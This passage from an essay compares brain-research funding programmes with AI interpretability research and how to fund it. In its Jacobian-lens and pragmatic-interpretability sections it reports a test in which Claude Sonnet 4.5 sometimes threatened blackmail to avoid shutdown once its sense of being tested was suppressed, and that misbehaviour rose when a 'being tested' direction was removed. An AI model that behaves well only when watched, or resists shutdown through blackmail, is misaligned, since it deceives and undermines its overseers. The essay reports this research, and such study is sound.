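In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no feature network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It works out which words a given set of activations makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later:

J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h

word scores = softmax(U · norm(J h))

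- h is the vector at the layer under study, and h_last is the vector at the last layer, for the same token or a later one.
- The derivative measures how much a small change in h would change h_last. The team averaged it over a thousand prompts, so that J would reflect general tendencies instead of one context.
- U is the model's own matrix for turning final vectors into scores for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

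For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" partway through the layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changes the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the team replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern in four questions, about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so the model was apparently using one shared representation for all four questions.

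These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the team removed them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

Anthropic also used the lens to check models for bad behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never resorted to blackmail, but the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, which its answers alone would not have revealed.

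In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. It also does not show how the model computed the concepts it finds.

Anthropic published outside reviews alongside the paper, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The first is by Stanislas Dehaene, who left the HBP in 2014 when its leaders cut his subproject, and Lionel Naccache. Their theory of consciousness had helped inspire the paper. They wrote that swapping one concept for another, as Anthropic had done, "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also listed differences from the brain, such as the near-absence of self-sustaining activity.

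Another reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors. He reproduced the central results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and got useful readings from as few as ten short prompts. This is encouraging for outside researchers because it shows the method works beyond Anthropic's own models and does not need a large budget.

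### Full understanding or useful tools

The best-known goal for the field comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wants an "MRI for AI", an examination that would probably find most of a model's serious faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei says he would "bet strongly" on a reliable MRI within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal may describe a less demanding version of the MRI. If it doesn't, it is several years earlier than his own forecast.

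Amodei wanted to hurry because he thought AI might become extremely powerful by 2026 or 2027, before anyone could check it properly. He acknowledged that researchers still had far to go. They had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized Claude model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so by that estimate they had found at most 3%.

Google DeepMind's team gave up on near-complete reverse engineering the same year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they had been "disappointed by the amount of progress" from such work, their own and other people's. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately these rebuilt a model's activations with few features. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say what the improvement allowed them to do.

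The team learned more when it gave the autoencoders specific jobs. Detectors built from a few features mostly did no better than ordinary detectors on unfamiliar data, though the team had expected them to. Using features to make a model forget information also worked poorly. The features were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The team kept using autoencoders for that purpose but gave research on them a lower priority.

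Their main example of a better approach comes from Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, much like the Texas comparison above, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team now starts with simple methods like this one. It tries to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks, then looks for a task on today's models whose solution would be evidence of progress towards safer future ones.

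Within days Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full understanding in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold for a while, but nobody knows when it will fail. He argues that understanding why a safety method works gives researchers a better chance of predicting whether it will work on a very different future model.

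Gao's evidence comes from small models that OpenAI trained to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task and examined what was left. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao says his team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, larger and sparser models could be more capable and still have simpler circuits.

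The comparison favours Gao's team, as he partly admits, because they built new models to be simple while the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing one. He also accepts that this approach can't scale to the largest models by itself. He hopes to understand a model like GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model of 2018, and use what researchers learn there on GPT-2. The Brain Activity Map also proposed starting small, with a worm's 302 neurons.

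Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work. They can test whether a labelled explanation predicts a feature's activity well enough to replace it, and whether a circuit still works when they disable the rest of the model. But he says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests so far, which supports DeepMind's view that full understanding is far away.

A commenter on Gao's post argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, so "full human understanding" is impossible. The commenter adds that if Gao would settle for explanations that are merely more reliable, it is unclear how his programme differs from the pragmatic one. I think this second objection is harder for Gao to answer.

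The pragmatic approach also has critics. One reader commented on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that asking for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, also objects to judging the research by chosen safety tasks. Nanda and colleagues had partly anticipated these objections. They warn that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only explicit admissions, and they say others may reasonably continue to pursue full reverse engineering as one bet among several.

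By July 2026 the two sides had moved closer in practice. Nanda accepted that the Jacobian lens reveals a kind of working memory, and wanted to use it on Google's Gemini models. He expected it to suggest hypotheses, with many false alarms. He would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, but said that basically no existing technique can be relied on to do so. Amodei's 2027 target was therefore still a long way off, even though his company had produced one of the year's most useful tools.

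### Who pays and who decides

Much of this work comes from teams inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose managers can change its direction without asking a funding agency. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers. At a guessed $500,000 each per year, they would cost $15–30 million a year, excluding computing.

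The field also has a shared list of problems but no shared budget. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from companies, non-profit groups and universities such as Harvard and MIT.

University researchers often lack the computers to study large models. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold. The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers inspect and change the internals of this and other open models remotely, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Northeastern University (2024) announced in May of that year that the NSF had awarded it $9 million for NDIF. Some of NDIF's computing power comes from DeltaAI, a publicly funded cluster in Illinois,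 according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF now offers free access, but only to open models, so outside researchers can't use it to study Claude or Gemini.

Other public money is less specific to interpretability. According to Boston University's summary, an NSF call offers up to $35 million for one organisation to run a national AI research resource, with interpretability as part of one of four goals. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness but provided no money for it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, have both included interpretability in wider calls for safety research.

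| Funder | Purpose | Sum and date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Their own research teams | Not established | Budgets for staff and computing |
| NSF | NDIF | $9 million, announced May 2024 | HigherGov lists $6.2 million committed by October 2025 |
| NSF | Operating a national AI research resource | Up to $35 million over up to five years | Share for interpretability |
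| US government, AI Action Plan | Proposed DARPA-led programme | No sum in the plan, July 2025 | Any later spending |
| UK AI Security Institute | Alignment Project | £15 million at launch, July 2025 | Share for interpretability |
| European Union | Interpretability research | Not established | Calls and sums |
| Open Philanthropy | Call for technical AI safety research | About $40 million, February 2025 | Share for interpretability |
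| Private investors | Goodfire, an interpretability start-up | $50 million, April 2025 | Split between research and products |

The sums in the table don't add up to total spending on interpretability, because several also cover much other work and the companies' budgets are missing. The table lists little public money dedicated to interpretability. The whole NDIF grant is about 2% of what the BRAIN Initiative received in 2026.

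### How these efforts compare with the brain programmes

Amodei's MRI is the closest match to Markram's promise, because it combines a grand goal with a date. But unlike the Human Brain Project, Anthropic does not control other laboratories' grants, and a researcher who thinks its goal is mistaken can work elsewhere. Anthropic has also released the code for the Jacobian lens and helped to put a demonstration online for open models. However, Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, which could give it a reason to share less.

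NDIF and the British and philanthropic calls are more like the BRAIN Initiative. The calls let groups propose their own projects on listed topics, and NDIF provides equipment that many groups can use without agreeing on a theory. NDIF also resembles EBRAINS, though its purpose is narrower and it did not grow out of a project to build one model of everything.

DeepMind's pragmatic programme fits neither pattern. Its researchers choose a problem first and then use whatever method works, even if it has little to do with interpretability. This is closer to what Hansel wanted from the HBP, which was a list of important questions it could realistically answer. Goodfire also differs because its investors expect a return. The company says in *On optimism for interpretability* that it can engineer frontier AI systems that people can understand, and it also wants to use interpretability to steer training.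 If customers pay for that, Goodfire could fund research for years without a government programme, but it would have less reason to study questions that no customer needs answered.

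## Which lessons carry over to funding interpretability

A funder with a large sum for interpretability could draw five lessons from the two brain programmes. Some have better evidence than others, and some need adapting for a field that studies software.

### Set goals that can fail

Markram made a promise whose failure would be obvious. In a 2009 talk, he said that a supercomputer could model the brain within ten years (Bernard, 2021, *The Beauty and the Beast*), and he later gave the HBP the same deadline. By 2023, no such model existed. The HBP's written commitment, however, was to infrastructure for understanding the brain. Engineers could test whether the databases worked, but no result could have shown that the databases had failed to advance that understanding.

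The BRAIN Initiative's promise of a "comprehensive, mechanistic understanding" was no easier to test, but outsiders could check whether some of its projects, such as the cell census, had met their goals.

O'Leary's remark that the HBP might not have won its money without an extravagant goal is a serious objection. If he is right, applicants who promise only what they can deliver may lose to people who promise more. This matters less to a foundation that has already decided to pay for interpretability than to a government programme, which would have to compete with other causes for money. The programme's organisers could keep an ambitious aim for the programme as a whole and require a specific test in each grant, roughly as the BRAIN Initiative did.

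This lesson transfers well, because interpretability researchers can set stricter tests than neuroscientists can. A funder could pay one group to train hidden faults into several models and a second group to find them without being told what they are. The funder would decide beforehand how many faults the second group had to find and how many false alarms it could raise. A failure would be informative, though a pass would not prove that a method is reliable, because planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Anthropic's goal of detecting "most model problems" by 2027 could be tested this way if someone listed the problems in advance.

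### Count premises, not grants

The HBP was broader than the single bet on simulation that people often describe. Bernard calls modelling the brain one objective of the project. *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, a commentary by a participant, describes the HBP as a merger of several existing European projects. One group had already spent years combining experiments and theory with brain-inspired computers, and its work continued inside the HBP "almost intact". The brain atlas and the epilepsy models did not depend on detailed simulation either, so the project still had results when the simulation of a human brain did not materialise. The HBP is therefore better evidence that variety helps than that a lack of it is dangerous. Its mistake was to let three people who favoured computing cut work that did not fit their plan.

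The BRAIN Initiative spread its money over seven priorities and hundreds of laboratories. But *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, another commentary on the same debate, argues that much of its work faces the problem that Markram's simulation failed to address. Nobody knows how to work out what a large number of neurons compute together when each one is complicated and slightly different. Separate grants can all depend on the same assumption, in this case that better measurements would lead to explanations.

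The same could easily happen in interpretability. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both invested heavily in networks that break a model's activations into features, and DeepMind's team was disappointed. If a funder gave 40 groups a grant each, 30 of them might use such networks. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that starting from small parts with no theory does not avoid the problem. Somebody still has to choose which parts to study and which behaviours to test, and those choices rest on assumptions that nobody may have examined. The paper cites a verdict that efforts to map the brain's connections from the bottom up "overpromised and underdelivered". Mineault and colleagues, who wrote partly for funders of AI safety, also advise against betting heavily on one level of description, such as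 the brain's tasks, its algorithms or its cells.

However, spreading money too thinly can leave every project unfinished. Ten incompatible maps, each covering a tenth of a fly's brain, would have been much less useful than the one complete map. The lesson carries over to interpretability, but a funder should ask how many of its projects would survive if a particular assumption turned out to be wrong.

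### Keep applicants out of the decision

The two programmes differed most clearly in who could vote on grants. HBP board members voted on funding for their own projects, while NIH reviewers have to leave the discussion of any application where they have a conflict of interest.

Impartial reviewers can still make bad decisions. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. When he applied for a renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result.

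Capecchi needed the freedom to change his plans after he had won his grant, not a vote on whether to award it. A funder can give researchers that freedom without letting applicants judge their own proposals.

The rule against self-dealing carries over to interpretability almost unchanged, but it would be harder to apply. The field has only a few hundred researchers, and many of them work for three companies. An Anthropic employee may be the person best qualified to judge a proposal to look for faults in Claude, but has an interest in the outcome. A funder would probably have to recruit some reviewers from neighbouring fields such as statistics and neuroscience. It should also publish its reviewers' names, which the European Commission refused to do for the HBP.

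### Pay for tools that outsiders will use

Many outside institutions signed up for EBRAINS, but hardly anyone used the HBP's platform for sharing hospital data. The BRAIN Initiative had more success with its enhancer viruses, partly because it provided separate, fairly small amounts of funding to make and distribute them.

But interpretability may not be short of tools. Nanda could try Anthropic's Jacobian lens on an open model without waiting for a funder to pay for a new tool. New tools also do not settle what counts as an explanation, as Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor showed.

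This lesson therefore transfers only in part. A funder should spend less on inventing instruments and more on things that companies and doctoral students have little reason to maintain. These include computing time on large open models, which NDIF provides, well-kept software, and a shared collection of models with known faults. The funder could also make later payments depend on how many outside groups return to a tool, which the HBP's user counts did not measure.

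### Plan for the years after the first grant

Neither programme managed this well. The Commission rejected EBRAINS's application for more funding six months before the HBP ended, and Congress let the BRAIN Initiative's budget fall by more than half in two years. These episodes show that sudden cuts disrupt research, but they don't show that secure funding improves it. Azoulay and colleagues have some of the best evidence on whether it does.

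"Incentives and Creativity" compared 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still depended on outside grants, especially from the NIH. HHMI chose people instead of projects. It usually supported them for at least two terms of about five years, was lenient at the first review and gave anyone it dropped two more years of money. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure.

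The two groups were not equally successful to begin with. Azoulay and colleagues therefore left out 49 scientists who had no good match, gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI group, and compared how much each group's output changed. They estimated that an HHMI appointment

- raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%;
- raised the number among the most cited 1% of papers by 96%;
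- raised the number of flops, papers with a lower citation ranking than anything the scientist had published before, by 35%.

The increase in flops suggests that the scientists took more risks, as HHMI had urged them to. The gains appeared only four or five years after they were appointed.

HHMI did not choose people at random, so its judges may have spotted scientists who were about to do well anyway. HHMI investigators also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear whether the scheme would work on a larger scale, since HHMI picks only exceptional people. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, which the blog Nintil finds "perhaps too good to be true".

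Secure funding can protect failing projects. Frégnac (2023), in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, writes that when massive funds are waiting, a project "once launched, ought not to derail", whatever its critics say. HHMI partly avoided this by ending about 16% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remaining ones after the second. Interpretability funders could copy this arrangement by giving good researchers and useful shared services several years of secure funding, without guaranteeing money for any particular theory.

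### Where a model differs from a brain

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a model they have access to, and can easily change any of them. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain why this helps. A neuroscientist may be able to use an animal's brain activity to tell what the animal is looking at without knowing whether the brain itself uses that activity. An interpretability researcher can test this in a model by altering the activations and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

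Another problem is that a detector meant for one concept may instead respond to something that tends to occur with it. Researchers also seldom know which algorithm to look for, because people usually train models on tasks for which nobody could write one. Vilas and colleagues cite a study of a GPT model in which locating the part that carries a fact did not tell researchers where to edit the fact. They warn that such incomplete explanations can give a false sense of understanding.

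These difficulties are a reason to spend more on validation and concepts than on measurement. For example, He and colleagues recommend starting with small networks trained on simple mathematics, where researchers know what a solution should look like. Because models are easy to measure, interpretability funders have more reason to set testable goals and less reason to copy the BRAIN Initiative's emphasis on instruments.

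AI models also change much faster than brains. The mouse brain will barely change over the coming decades, so laboratories can keep using the BRAIN Initiative's atlas of its cells. A company may replace a model within months, and a five-year project to map it could finish long after people had stopped using it. This is a reason to fund methods that researchers can quickly rerun on the next model, rather than large atlases of a single one. But each new model also gives researchers a chance to test whether an explanation applies more widely.

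Companies control access to the strongest AI models, a problem neither brain programme faced with the brains it studied. This is a reason for some central organisation. Forty small groups negotiating separately with Anthropic or Google would have little influence, while one large funder might win access for all of them. If the funder failed, the groups could study open models and accept the risk that their findings would not apply to the strongest ones.

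The most awkward difference between neuroscience and interpretability may be the time available. Amodei thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anyone who expects it soon cannot wait for a ten-year programme, or even for the four or five years that HHMI's scientists needed. That favours short grants and practical work with existing methods. Interpretability research might produce results faster, because an experiment on a model can take hours and one on mice can take months, but nobody seems to have measured this. Urgency also tempts people to promise too much. A funder unsure how much time there is could split its money between work that should help within two years and work that may need ten.

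### What two cases can show

The HBP and the BRAIN Initiative differed in their goals, governance, funders, scientific culture and budgets. If one did better, any of these differences could be the reason. Separating the effects of these five factors would take at least six programmes with different combinations of them, even if each factor added or subtracted a fixed amount of success. There is also no agreed measure of success for either programme.

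Comparisons within a programme are somewhat better. The HBP produced more after its reform, with the same main funder and many of the same scientists. But the reform changed the leaders, rules and priorities together, and most projects produce more in their later years. The lesson about self-dealing has firmer support because there is also a record of who controlled the HBP's board, what they cut and who left as a result.

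Studies of many research teams might seem to offer a way out. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured how far each paper displaced earlier work:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
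- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

A paper's disruption score, D, is 1 if later papers cite it but never its references, and −1 if every later paper that cites either the paper or its references cites both. About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by teams of ten. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to behave like venture capitalists and support many small, "largely disconnected" efforts. He and his co-authors make an exception for experiments that need one huge collaboration, such as the Large Hadron Collider.

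Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They argue that it comes mainly from how D is calculated. Larger teams cite more references, and a paper with a long list is more likely to share at least one reference with the papers that cite it, which raises B and lowers D. When Huang and Xie randomly removed references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, the larger teams scored higher. They got the same result with a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores.

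Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defended the original result the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that count as developing earlier ideas under D, 106 count as disruptive under the new index. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself cannot produce a negative score on the new index, and most papers cite many such references. When they compared papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams were still more likely to produce work that strongly developed existing ideas.

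*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) is probably the most useful study for a funder. Leibel and Bornmann tried many defensible statistical analyses and found that larger teams scored lower on disruption, but by so little that they questioned whether the difference matters in practice. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) add that small teams' most important work may take a decade or more to show its effect, which is too long for a funder who needs results in five years.

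These studies don't directly answer the question about consortia, because they measure how many people wrote each paper, not how many belonged to a programme. A consortium of 500 scientists can publish papers by teams of three, and separate laboratories can jointly write a paper with dozens of authors. Wu and colleagues also found exceptions in engineering and computer science, possibly because their data left out conference papers. Interpretability is part of computer science, and its researchers publish much of their work at conferences or online, so this result is a weak basis for choosing the size of their teams.

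### An illustration with $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend evenly over five years. It can give the money to one consortium that is trying to explain a whole model by breaking its activations into features, or divide it among many groups with different approaches. At the end of the second year, a test shows that features cannot explain a whole model. All the figures below are invented to illustrate the choice. In this example, 80% of the consortium's work depends on features, compared with 30% of the separate groups' work, and winding a project down takes six months.

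| | One consortium | Many separate grants |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending that depends on features | $16 million of $20 million | $6 million of $20 million |
| Spent on features by the end of year two | $32 million | $12 million |
| Spent on features by year five if nobody stops the work | $80 million | $30 million |
| Spent on features if the funder stops the work | $40 million | $15 million |
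| Left for everything else if the funder stops the work | $60 million | $85 million |

The separate grants lose less in every case, but much of the difference depends on whether the funder can stop the work. A consortium with a firm review after two years would spend $40 million on the failed idea. Separate grants that nobody could stop would cost $30 million. If the funder had paid for all five years in advance, it would have nothing left to redirect. If it had funded people instead of projects, as HHMI does, the researchers could change direction without waiting for a formal review.

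The assumed 30% matters just as much. If three-quarters of the separate groups had chosen features because the method was fashionable, they would spend $75 million on it by year five, nearly as much as the consortium. Under either design, some of that spending would still have value, because software, computers and trained staff can be useful for other work. The HBP's computing centres and atlas still had value even though the project did not produce a simulation of the human brain.

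The consortium looks better if features do work. If a complete explanation costs $50 million, the consortium could afford to finish it, while the separate groups would have only $30 million between them and would probably duplicate some work. A funder confident in one method would therefore have good reason to concentrate its money. That confidence is hard to justify in interpretability at present, since by Gao's own account no existing method passes the strictest tests.
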